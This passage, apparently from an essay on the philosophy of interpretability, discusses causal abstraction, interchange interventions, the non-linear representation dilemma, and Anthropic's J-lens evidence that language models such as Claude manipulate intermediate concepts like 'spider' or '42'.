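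The stone's map covers only what actually happened, whereas a program also determines what would have happened with a different input. Chalmers replied to Putnam in 1996 that a system must also have separate parts corresponding to the parts of the computation's state, and that those parts must affect each other as the computation requires. This requirement is hard to check in detail in a stone or a brain but much easier to check in a neural network, because researchers can set any activation to any value and see what happens.

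### A network that compares pairs

Psychologists have long used a task in which a person or an animal sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the relation within the first pair is the same as within the second. Two circles and two squares count as "same", because both pairs match. A circle with a square and a star with a triangle also do, because neither pair matches. Humans and chimpanzees can do this task, while pigeons and most other primates tested have failed. Some researchers concluded that the task requires a system of symbols, and that neural networks would not generalise correctly.

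The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the first pair match and 0 if they don't, and B₂ is defined the same way for the second pair. The answer is "same" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote a small network by hand that solves a version of the task in which each object is just a 0 or a 1. Its first layer has four units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

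The second layer has four more:

k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = h₁ + h₂, k₄ = h₃ + h₄

The output is

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

We read an output of 0 as "same" and anything above 0 as "different". There is one kind of input for each combination of matching and non-matching pairs:

| Input | First layer | Second layer | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
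| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | same |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | different |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | different |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | same |

The network only adds, multiplies and replaces negative numbers with zero, and the question is whether in doing so it also computes B₁ and B₂. The units h₃ and h₄ are natural candidates for B₂, because both are 0 when the second pair match and one of them is 1 when they don't.

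To test this, we swap in the values that h₃ and h₄ have on another input. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) calls this swap an interchange intervention, the original input the base and the other input the source. If the base is (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source is (0, 1, 1, 1), h₃ and h₄ are both 0 on the source. Putting those values into the base run makes the first layer (0, 0, 0, 0), so the output falls from 0.01 to 0 and the answer changes from "different" to "same". The algorithm also answers "same" if we keep B₁ from the base and take B₂ from the source, since both are then 1.

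When the same swap is made with (1, 0, 0, 1) as the base, the first layer becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and the answer changes from "same" to "different". The algorithm again requires this change, because the first pair don't match and the second pair now count as matching. If h₃ and h₄ only pushed the output towards one answer, the swap could not have opposite effects on the two bases.

There are 16 possible bases and 16 possible sources, so there are 256 such swaps, and the network and the algorithm agree on all of them. The share of swaps on which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy, here 100%. Stated generally, an algorithm H is a causal abstraction of a network L if there is a map τ from the network's states to the algorithm's states, and a map ω from changes to the network to changes to the algorithm, such that

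τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every change i that ω covers. In words, we get the same result whether we change the network, run it and translate the outcome, or translate the change, make it in the algorithm and run that.

The match between network and algorithm holds for states that some input produces, but not necessarily for others. For example, no input makes h₃ and h₄ both 1. If we set both to 1 by hand when the first pair match, the output is 0.02, or "different", although the two units are equal.

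This network computes B₂ by doing arithmetic, and the results of the 256 swaps make that true. If the third and fourth inputs stand for two facial expressions, h₃ and h₄ also seem to meet Harding's criteria for representing that the expressions match. They carry the information, the rest of the network uses it, and setting them wrongly makes the answer wrong in the way we would expect.

In a network that had learned the task by training, Geiger and others had earlier found no group of units that corresponded to B₁ or B₂. But after they rotated a layer's activations into new coordinates, they could match coordinates to variables, and swapping those coordinates had the same effects as swapping the variables in the algorithm. The rotation is an alignment map, a function that translates a network's activations into an algorithm's variables. For a realist this is encouraging, because nobody designed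 the network to work that way. But the result depends on translating the activations before looking for the variables, which raises the question of how much translation is acceptable.

### A circuit with no variable for the second pair

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the problem with another circuit for the same task. It also has two intermediate variables, D₁ and D₂. Like B₁, D₁ is 1 if the first pair match. D₂ is the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four inputs in a single step. The output copies D₂, and nothing in the circuit depends on D₁.

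No variable here stands for the second pair, but the second pair match exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), for example, D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, so the second pair don't match. We can therefore define a map on which B₁ is D₁, and B₂ is 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise.

Interventions also work under this map, though they are unusual. To set B₂ to 1 ("match"), we have to replace the rule for D₂ with "copy D₁", because fixing D₂ at one value would fix the output regardless of the first pair. The circuit then outputs "same" when the first pair match and "different" when they don't, as the algorithm would with B₂ set to 1. The two-step algorithm is therefore an exact causal abstraction of the circuit, if we allow this translation.

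Geiger, Harding and Icard think there is a sense in which the circuit represents each of the two relations, including whether the second pair match. The vehicle for these representations would have to be something like an operation on the circuit, rather than a variable or a set of values. They also say that if an agent solved the task this way, we might not want to explain its success by saying that it represents whether two faces have the same expression.

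The reluctance seems justified, and Harding's requirement of use explains why. D₁ and D₂ together carry the information about the second pair, but the circuit never combines them, and the comparison happens only in the researcher's map. Only D₂ affects the output, and D₂ alone isn't enough to determine whether the second pair match.

### Any algorithm in any network

The map in that example is slightly unnatural. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if we allow any map at all, provided that it is reversible and works layer by layer. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

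- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is with texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these conditions are easy to meet, at least approximately. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second, if we ignore rounding. The last condition requires the algorithm to give the same answers as the network, so the theorem doesn't imply that a network for comparing pairs also plays chess. But if two algorithms reach those answers by completely different steps, the theorem implies that the network implements both.

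The proof shows how this is possible. Since no two inputs produce the same activations, the activations at any layer identify the whole input. The map gives each variable of the algorithm its own copy of this identifier. An interchange intervention then combines identifiers from different inputs in a way that no ordinary input would. For each combination, the map determines the algorithm's answer and selects unused activations from which the network gives that answer. There are always enough of these because a layer has vastly more possible activations than there are inputs. In effect, the map runs the algorithm, and the network only outputs the result.

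Sutter and colleagues looked for such maps in practice by training reversible neural networks to serve as alignment maps. Even on models with random weights, the most complex maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% on the task of comparing pairs, where guessing gives about 50%.

They also used the language task on which Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small, where the model has to work out that John gave the book to Mary. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order the second time. Of the Pythia models they tested, which had 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task, yet the maps reached 100% on untrained models of every size. An untrained model can't name the right person, but the researchers had trained the map on a million swaps until the right name came out.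 As with the SAEs trained on random networks, a score that an untrained model can reach is weak evidence about what a trained one has learned.

Even complex maps failed on a third algorithm for comparing pairs, which stores a copy of the first object, scoring only about 50%. When the researchers trained a map on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples, so it could memorise a small set of swaps but could not learn a rule that covered the rest. A more important test used the language task with names that were not in the map's training data. The complex map still scored 100% on the trained model, and a linear one did reasonably well, but the researchers could no longer find an alignment that worked for the random model.

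### Several algorithms in one small network

Problems can also arise without powerful maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Several algorithms can compute XOR from simpler steps. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then whether either condition holds. Méloux and colleagues tested just two candidate algorithms, searching every group of units in the network for their intermediate variables. Both algorithms achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, each at more than one place in the network.

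Working in the other direction gave no better results. The researchers looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own and found many. Each part had several consistent ways to assign logical steps to its units. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the corresponding point that a given network and algorithm can have more than one alignment map between them.

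XOR has only four possible inputs, which give 16 combinations of base and source, so it isn't surprising that testing them all fails to separate two algorithms. A language model has vastly more inputs, which give researchers many more chances to tell algorithms apart. But it also has far more units, and nobody can search all the alternatives. Researchers who report that a language model implements some algorithm have usually tested a handful of candidates they thought of in advance.

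Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control the network can accept several explanations. A realist who says that the model gets to "Austin" by way of Texas has a harder claim to defend, because another algorithm that fits equally well might have no step for Texas.

### Which maps to accept

The simplest way to block the theorem is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This excludes the odd circuit, since applying a threshold to a weighted sum of D₁ and D₂ cannot determine whether they are equal. Results from the largest Pythia model also support the restriction. Complex maps scored nearly 100% throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The scores of linear maps rose roughly as the model's own performance did. Geiger, Harding and Icard also say they know of no pretrained large language model in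 which researchers have found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation.

But it is hard to say why a network that computes with nonlinear steps should have to store its variables linearly. Some small networks trained to repeat sequences don't, and instead store a symbol as a direction and its place in the sequence as the size of the activation along that direction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* concedes that its evidence for linear maps is only an intuition. It also found cases where a linear map scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps can learn some of the task themselves.

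Linear maps can also connect things that the model keeps separate. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a unit that records whether the subject is a man or a woman and affects nothing. Suppose this unit is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and the direction for number is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The values are then (−2, −1) for "the man" and (2, −1) for "the woman". If we replace the component of "the man" along the diagonal between the gender and number directions with that of "the woman", its values change from (−2, −1) to (0, 1), and the model writes "are". The swap makes it look as though the model makes a verb plural because its subject is a woman, which it never does.

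This resembles the dormant route in the three-unit network of Makelov and colleagues, but here the model normally uses the part that changes the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations and found such features in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. So restricting the maps to linear ones rules out the worst cases, but some false ones remain.

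Another answer is to require natural vehicles, meaning states that are real parts of how the system works and not products of a clever map. With this requirement, we classify the stone and the odd circuit correctly, but it is hard to say what makes a vehicle natural without listing the cases we like. If explaining a system just means knowing how to control it and how it would respond to various changes, we have no grounds to reject even a bizarre map, because it gives perfect control over every variable in the algorithm. The naturalness requirement therefore needs a different justification.

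We might instead settle what a network's states represent on independent grounds, and accept only algorithms that fit. The accounts of Millikan and Dretske would help with random models, because training has not given their states a function. They help less with a trained model that fits two algorithms, because training selected the whole network for its answers and may not favour one algorithm over the other. This approach also risks circularity, because on many accounts a state gets its content partly from its role in the system, and identifying that role requires knowing which algorithm the system runs.

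Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer to accept that a network can easily count as implementing an algorithm, and to ask more of explanations. They think an abstraction of this kind would be enough if we only wanted to explain a fixed set of answers from one network at one moment. But we almost always want to predict, from a small sample of what the system does, how it will handle new inputs or behave after more training. An algorithm explains the system well if it helps us make those predictions, and the bizarre maps don't help.

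We need something similar to make sense of mistakes. Suppose a network follows the two-step algorithm perfectly except that it treats one pair of different faces as matching. To say that it misrepresents those faces, we have to prefer the two-step algorithm to one that is identical except that its B₂ is 1 for that pair. This second algorithm is less simple, but it fits the network exactly, and according to it the network made no mistake. This is the "Texas or Oklahoma" problem again. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that we might prefer the simpler algorithm because simpler algorithms tend to predict better, or because the larger system treats the odd answer as an error and tends to correct it.

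If the right algorithm is the one that best serves our purposes, then whether a model represents Texas seems to depend partly on us. A realist may find this uncomfortably close to the as-if reading, but our purposes only determine which questions we ask. For the language task, the question was whether an alignment map would still work on new names. It did for the trained model but not for the random one, and that difference would exist whatever anyone wanted to explain.

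## Evidence that models operate on intermediate concepts

A realist says that a model represents Texas and gets to "Austin" by manipulating that representation. Manipulation here means that the model forms a representation on the way to its answer, a later operation takes it as input, and other operations can also use it as input.

A pocket calculator operates on an intermediate value when it works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. It forms 21 and then doubles it, and the same step could have doubled 30. The calculator could also have squared the 21 or displayed it. A printed table that lists 49 next to the expression has no intermediate value to use in these ways. A frog's internal state for worms is somewhere in between, because the frog forms it and uses it to aim at the worm, but may have no other use for it.

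| Part of manipulation | What a realist predicts | What a sceptic might predict |
|---|---|---|
| The content is formed | A Texas state appears before the answer | The state appears only alongside the answer, or not at all |
| An operation takes it as input | Putting California in its place gives "Sacramento" | The change has no effect, or works only because it carries part of the answer |
| Other operations can use it | The same change also alters answers to other questions about the state | Each kind of question has its own pathway, so the change affects one at most |

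The sceptic in the right-hand column thinks the model's internal state for Texas is a by-product. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such a state to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Experiments on manipulation can refute this scoreboard view, but they can only narrow the wider dispute, because the as-if reading doesn't require the state to be a by-product.

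### Capitals and planned rhymes

The Dallas experiment by Lindsey and colleagues bears on the first two parts. Besides California, they put in features from prompts about Georgia, British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire, and Claude 3.5 Haiku named Atlanta, Victoria, Beijing and Constantinople. The features for places that weren't U.S. states had to be injected more strongly, perhaps because they fit less naturally into the mechanism. So the step that finds a capital works on a range of inputs, but it doesn't handle them all alike.

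When Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed the features for "capital", the model answered "Texas". When they suppressed the Texas features instead, it named other states' capitals. We would expect this if the model combines two separable things, a place and a request for its capital.

The researchers replaced the planned word in the rhyming couplet as well as suppressing it. When they added features for "green" at the end of the first line, the model wrote a second line that led up to "green" and ended with it. The planned word therefore affects the words before it, as a goal would. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the model didn't plan or their transcoder missed the plan, and they don't know which.

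The tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. They show that the model can work through an intermediate concept, but not how often it does.

### Deciding when to break a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes in geometrical detail an operation that a model performs on an internal state. Much text on the internet has lines of a fixed maximum width, and a model that continues such text has to predict where each line ends. Because the model receives tokens rather than characters, it has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. It also has to find the width of the earlier lines and check whether the next word will fit.

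Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters so far in the current line as a position on a curve that winds through about six dimensions of the residual stream. It represents the line width on a similar curve. Some of its attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention part) then compare the two positions. They first multiply the vectors by learned matrices, which can rotate one curve relative to the other.

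A circle is enough to show why rotation helps. Put a count of i characters at an angle of 3i degrees, so that a width of 60 is at 180 degrees. The dot product of two points on the circle is the cosine of the angle between them. Without rotation, it is highest when the count reaches 60, which is too late to choose a shorter word or start a new line. If one head turns the counts forward by 15 degrees and another by 30, their dot products peak earlier:

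| Characters so far | No rotation | Head turning 15° | Head turning 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 55 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

Together, the two heads' values give the number of characters left on the line. The real model has several such heads with different offsets. It then represents the number of characters left and the length of the next word along roughly perpendicular directions, so a threshold on a weighted sum of the two can determine whether the word fits. If five characters are left and the next word is "aluminum", the model starts a new line.

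The count can also be wrong. The characters "@@" mark the start of a block of changes in some code files, and inserting them into ordinary text can disturb the heads that do the counting. The model then misjudges where the line should end, which looks like misrepresentation in Harding's sense.

The line-length study gives an unusually complete account of the first two parts of manipulation, because it identifies the state, the operation and the geometry that makes the operation work. It doesn't show the third, so the count might be like the frog's state for worms and serve only one purpose, in this case breaking lines.

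### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for contents that many of a model's operations can use. They started with contents the model could put into words if the occasion arose, and found these with a tool they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which works in three steps.

1. Run the model on a passage and consider the residual stream at some layer ℓ and position t. Calculate how a tiny change there would change the residual stream at the end of the model, both at that position and at every later one. The result is a matrix of partial derivatives, called a Jacobian.
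2. Average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, which gives one matrix per layer:

J_ℓ = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)], for t′ ≥ t

3. To read an activation, multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own last step:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The matrix W_U and the softmax formula turn the model's final vector into probabilities, and norm is the usual rescaling. The output is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ. It therefore relies on every layer using the same coordinates as the final layer, which makes it unreliable in earlier layers.

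Averaging across passages separates a concept from its use in any one passage. Suppose a direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in each of three passages, but raises the score of "eight" by 1.5 only in the passage that asks about legs. The average increases are 1 for "spider" and 0.5 for "eight", so the lens associates the direction mainly with "spider".

The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all activations that are sums of a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than about 10% of its variance. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they mainly studied, the readings were mostly noise in the first third of the layers and became predictions of the next word in the last few.

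They used the same directions for swaps. If an activation contains 3 units of the "spider" direction and none of the "ant" direction, a swap leaves it with none of "spider" and 3 units of "ant", and changes nothing else. In general the two directions overlap, so the amounts have to be calculated together. With the two directions as the columns of a matrix V, and V⁺ as its pseudoinverse, the amounts are c = V⁺h, and the new activation is

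h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two entries of c. A swap at double strength makes the same change twice over, which in this example leaves −3 units of "spider" and 6 of "ant".

### Spiders, ants and sums

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" at every position, the answer changed to "6". They repeated this with 50 prompts that need an unstated intermediate step, choosing a replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

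Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than direct swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17%. This suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer. It is also evidence against another explanation, that the "spider" direction contains a little of "8" and the "ant" direction a little of "6", so the swap partly replaces the answer itself. In that case, both kinds of swap should work at the same depth.

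Arithmetic gives even better evidence that an operation takes the content as input. On (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in Opus 4.5, reaching the top of the list in that order. In Sonnet 4.5, the researchers then put 63 in the place of different intermediates:

| Swap | Answer that became much more likely | Calculation it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 42 replaced by 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| 21 replaced by 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
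| "doubled" replaced by "tripled" | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |

The effect of inserting 63 depended on which steps were still to come. If it had only pushed the model towards some number it associates with 63, the model should have favoured the same answer both times. The last swap suggests that the model can hold the operation in the J-space as well as the number. But swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space. Earlier work also found that Claude adds by a less tidy method than the one it describes.

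Swapping a planned rhyme had a similar effect. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, which the model ended with "the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the model ended the line with "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" is stronger evidence than the change in the rhyme itself, because it shows that the planned ending influenced an earlier word.

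These swaps all use directions that the lens supplied. To check that the J-space matters for reasoning, Gurnee and colleagues also built representations of intermediate concepts without the lens. For China, for example, they averaged the activations on prompts that imply China through different clues, and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They then split each representation into its J-space part, which typically accounted for 10–15% of the variance, and the rest. Across 90 prompts, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases, while swapping the rest did so in 28%. When they swapped the rest but held the concept's J-space values fixed, the figure fell to 6%. Most of what the model represents about China is therefore outside the J-space, but the small part inside it has most of the effect on the answer in this kind of reasoning.

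### One country, several questions

The third part of manipulation requires a model's contents to be available to different operations, much as a calculator can use 21 in any operation. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask different things about France, such as its capital, main language and continent. They swapped "France" for "China" in exactly the same way each time, and Sonnet 4.5 answered "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia".

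The full test had four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with four kinds of question in each and 12 swaps per question. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of the 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) at double strength. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Hugging Face, takes this as meaningful evidence of reuse but not of perfect control over the answer.

Success rates varied widely by category, however. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 swaps between countries succeeded, but none of the 48 between number words did. Months and animals were in between, with 34 successes out of 96. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept had been only weakly present along its lens direction. For number words, this could mean that the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them along directions the lens doesn't find.

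The results for countries are hard to reconcile with a separate pathway for each question. Anthropic argues that if Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each type of question, a single edit could have changed only one of the answers. This is right as long as the copies lie along different directions, but if they all lie along one direction, it is less clear what makes them separate.

The country test is limited in a different way. Its prompt contains the word "France", so the swap may replace something the model has just read rather than something it has worked out. Another experiment avoids this by using a sentence that only implies the country, mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model had to name either that country or a different one. When the researchers removed the "France" direction in the earlier layers of the J-space's working range, the model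 could still name France when asked for the implied country. But when asked for a different country, it wrongly answered France about five times as often as before. The model therefore uses the implied country in those layers to avoid naming it, although it doesn't need that information there to name it.

### What a swap leaves unchanged

Gurnee and colleagues also gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish that never mention the language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question:

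| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the country's currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar across eight passages in different languages. The lens showed the language's name about equally often in all the tasks, but the swap affected only those in which the model had to report the language or work something out from it. A state can therefore be present during a task without playing a role in it, even when it is essential to a different task on the same text. When the model continues the Spanish passage, for example, the word "Spanish" in the J-space seems to reflect the language without influencing the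 continuation.

Line length gives an even clearer case. When the model continued a passage with lines of fixed width, number words did not appear in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When asked for the length of a line, the model said "46" before the swap and "65" after it. When asked only for the first letter of the number, its answer changed from "F" to "S", as in "forty" and "sixty". So the model can make a count available for other operations, but seems to do so only when a question requires it. The curve it uses to break lines operates separately.

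Asking whether a model manipulates the concept of Spanish, or of line length, is therefore misleading unless the question names a task. To break a line, a model performs an elaborate operation on a representation of length. But if manipulation also requires that other operations can use the same state, the evidence for it comes from the questions about length rather than the line breaks.

The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version of this removal, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. Scores on classifying sentiment, judging grammar and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once, presumably because it didn't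 have to hold the written steps internally.

In a different experiment, the model received some JavaScript code and an instruction to imagine that the code was written in Python. The word "python" rose in the lens readings, but the output of a probe for real Python code, with the probe's J-space component removed, hardly changed. The model apparently kept its classification of the code and represented "Python" separately. This matters for the as-if reading because the "python" state was not tracking any property of the code, although it might have been tracking the word in the instruction. In similar experiments with categories and sums, mentioning a concept brought it into the J-space almost as reliably as telling the model to concentrate on it.

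### How much the lens builds in

Anthropic asked outside experts to respond to the work and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Several responses discuss the worry that the lens's results are guaranteed by how it is built. The lens selects directions by their effect on what the model says, so changing those directions naturally changes what the model says. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this for the simplest experiments, in which the model thinks of a sport and then names it.

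How the direction is constructed doesn't guarantee the spider result. A direction that makes the model more likely to say "spider" could have had no effect on how many legs it reports, or the swap could have made the model say "ant" instead of "6". The construction also doesn't imply that the same swap should change the name of an author but not the language of a continuation.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI, think the objection is stronger against some of the evidence from the model's weights. Gurnee and colleagues report that later parts of the network respond more strongly and more widely to J-lens directions than to ordinary ones, and take this as evidence that the J-space is a shared channel. Butlin and colleagues reply that a method that looks for directions with large effects on output will tend to find influential ones, even if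 each works through its own mechanism. They accept that the model has a privileged set of contents that it can report and reason with, but are less sure that these form a unified stream with shared mechanisms.

Models could manipulate concepts with or without a single shared channel for all of them. A model could operate on the concepts of France and 42 through different mechanisms, as long as several operations can use each concept. A shared channel would explain why so many operations can use the same content, but the swaps between countries are evidence of reuse whether or not such a channel exists.

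Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind considers another, less impressive explanation of the results, though he thinks it unlikely for Claude. The model might have a general direction for Frenchness and get "Paris" by adding a direction for capital cities to it. It would then work out "French" and "capital" in parallel, rather than first identifying France and then looking up its capital. Nanda doubts this because swapping the intermediate worked better than swapping the answer in the layers between the two. If both were forms of one general direction, the swaps should have worked about equally well.

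Nanda also suggests why a lens built from vocabulary might find variables the model uses. A model that recognises Michael Jordan retrieves "basketball" before it is clear whether the sport will come up. Many later parts of the network may need that fact, so it is efficient to store it in a consistent direction. Because the model sometimes uses the fact to output the word "basketball", that direction tends to align with the one for outputting the word. On this account, the lens works because it approximates the model's variables, and we should expect it to miss some and blur others.

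### Single words and failed swaps

The lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it has none for a concept whose name takes several tokens. In a test scenario involving blackmail, the lens showed only "black", and a reader had to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues think this explains some of the failed swaps, because the representation the model uses may not match any single token's direction.

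The template lens, a variant of the J-lens, has a direction for each of about 12,700 words. To find a word's direction, it averages the model's activations just before the word across many passages, then finds what best distinguishes that average from the averages for other words. Asked about the nationality of the composer of Swan Lake, the model answered "Russian". Swapping the template lens's directions for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the answer to "German", but swapping the J-lens's directions for "tch" and "beeth" did not. Across a larger set of prompts, the J-lens became much less effective as names took more tokens, while the template lens worked about equally well at every length. So at least some of the J-lens's failures are due to the tool itself. The template lens also has faults, such as sometimes skipping ahead to the final answer in early layers.

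This explanation may not account for every failed swap. The number words in the failed trials were single tokens, and so were the intermediate concepts in the 50 prompts where 30% of swaps failed. In some of those failures, the model may reach its answer by another route, as with the shortcut in the Dallas example. For now, the rate of successful swaps better measures how often this tool can redirect the model than how often the model reasons through concepts.

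Even with a perfect vocabulary, a reading that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" wouldn't show how the model connects them. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the J-space as a flat collection, and that the model may organise its contents into relations or roles that the lens cannot detect. The swaps suggest that the model does organise them in some way, since replacing 42 has a different effect from replacing 21, but they don't show how.

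### Outside assessments and replications

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory that inspired the study. In that theory, the human brain has many specialised systems and a limited shared workspace, whose contents become available to all of them. They regard the swaps as good evidence that information in Claude can be generally available in this way, and call them an experiment that "remains a dream for neuroscientists". Their judgment carries weight because they know what the corresponding evidence looks like in people. But they had an interest in the result, since it supports their theory, and they discussed the study with Anthropic over several rounds while it was in progress.

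At any moment, a few words score very high in the J-lens readings and the rest score low. Dehaene and Naccache say one would expect this from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols. In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown whether contents enter the J-space all at once or gradually. Gurnee and colleagues then mixed the embeddings of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, it was usually close to one country or the other, with a sharp switch between them.

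The researchers measured this switch without using the lens, so it isn't a product of how they chose the directions. It suggests that the model has settled on one country by the middle layers, and that later operations can use that country as input. However, a network could settle on one of two states without either state representing a country, so the result is also compatible with the view that models only behave as if they manipulate concepts.

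*J-Space*, an outside test of whether the findings extend beyond Anthropic's models, applied the lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, with a prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 of 34 and was the top word from layer 22 to 24, followed by anatomical words such as "legs" and "claws". The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The test reproduces the reading but not the swap, so it supports only the claim that the model forms the concept.

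Nanda reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. Nanda was already inclined to expect a working memory of this kind, but thinks the evidence is strong enough to convince sceptics too. On some of the Qwen prompts, though, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. One would expect this if the model had a general direction for Frenchness, so the parallel explanation remains possible for those prompts.

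## Telling a concept from a collection of heuristics

When researchers swapped an intermediate number inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, the answer changed to what the remaining steps would give for the new number. So the model seems to perform an operation on the number, but the swap doesn't show what kind. The model may have a method of adding that works for any two numbers, or a collection of heuristics that give the right sum for most of the numbers it is given. Sceptics suspect that heuristics account for much of what looks like the use of concepts.

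### Look-up, heuristics and algorithms

A look-up table stores answers to particular inputs, so a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. A heuristic is a rule that gives the right answer for many inputs because they share some pattern. For example, BERT tended to judge that one sentence implied another if it contained all of the other's words. That rule works on many datasets, but it wrongly treats "the dog chased the cat" as implying "the cat chased the dog". A general algorithm is a series of steps that works for every input of a given kind, such as the school method of adding numbers column by column and carrying.

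| Method | What it predicts for unseen inputs |
|---|---|
| Look-up table | No answer, or the answer to some stored input |
| Single heuristic | Right where the pattern holds, and wrong in a predictable way where it doesn't |
| Collection of heuristics | Right where enough of them favour the right answer, with patchy errors elsewhere |
| General algorithm | Right, apart from slips that become more likely as the number of steps grows |

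Concepts and collections of heuristics overlap. The school method of addition relies on a memorised table of single-digit sums, such as 6 + 9 = 15, and works for numbers of any length only because it applies the table again in every column.

A correct answer alone doesn't show how a model reached it. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who has to collect her children from school on an unfamiliar route. If she arrives home with them, she may have used a map, tried every road, or followed a habit of turning right that happened to lead to the school.

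### How language models add

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel routes. One estimates the sum, and the other works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. For example, if the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

When asked how it had found the answer, the model described carrying the one. Its training text probably contains many explanations of that method and very few of the method it uses, so we can't rely on a model's explanation of how it adds. But the wrong explanation isn't evidence that the model lacks a grasp of quantities, because a system can do something well without being able to report how.

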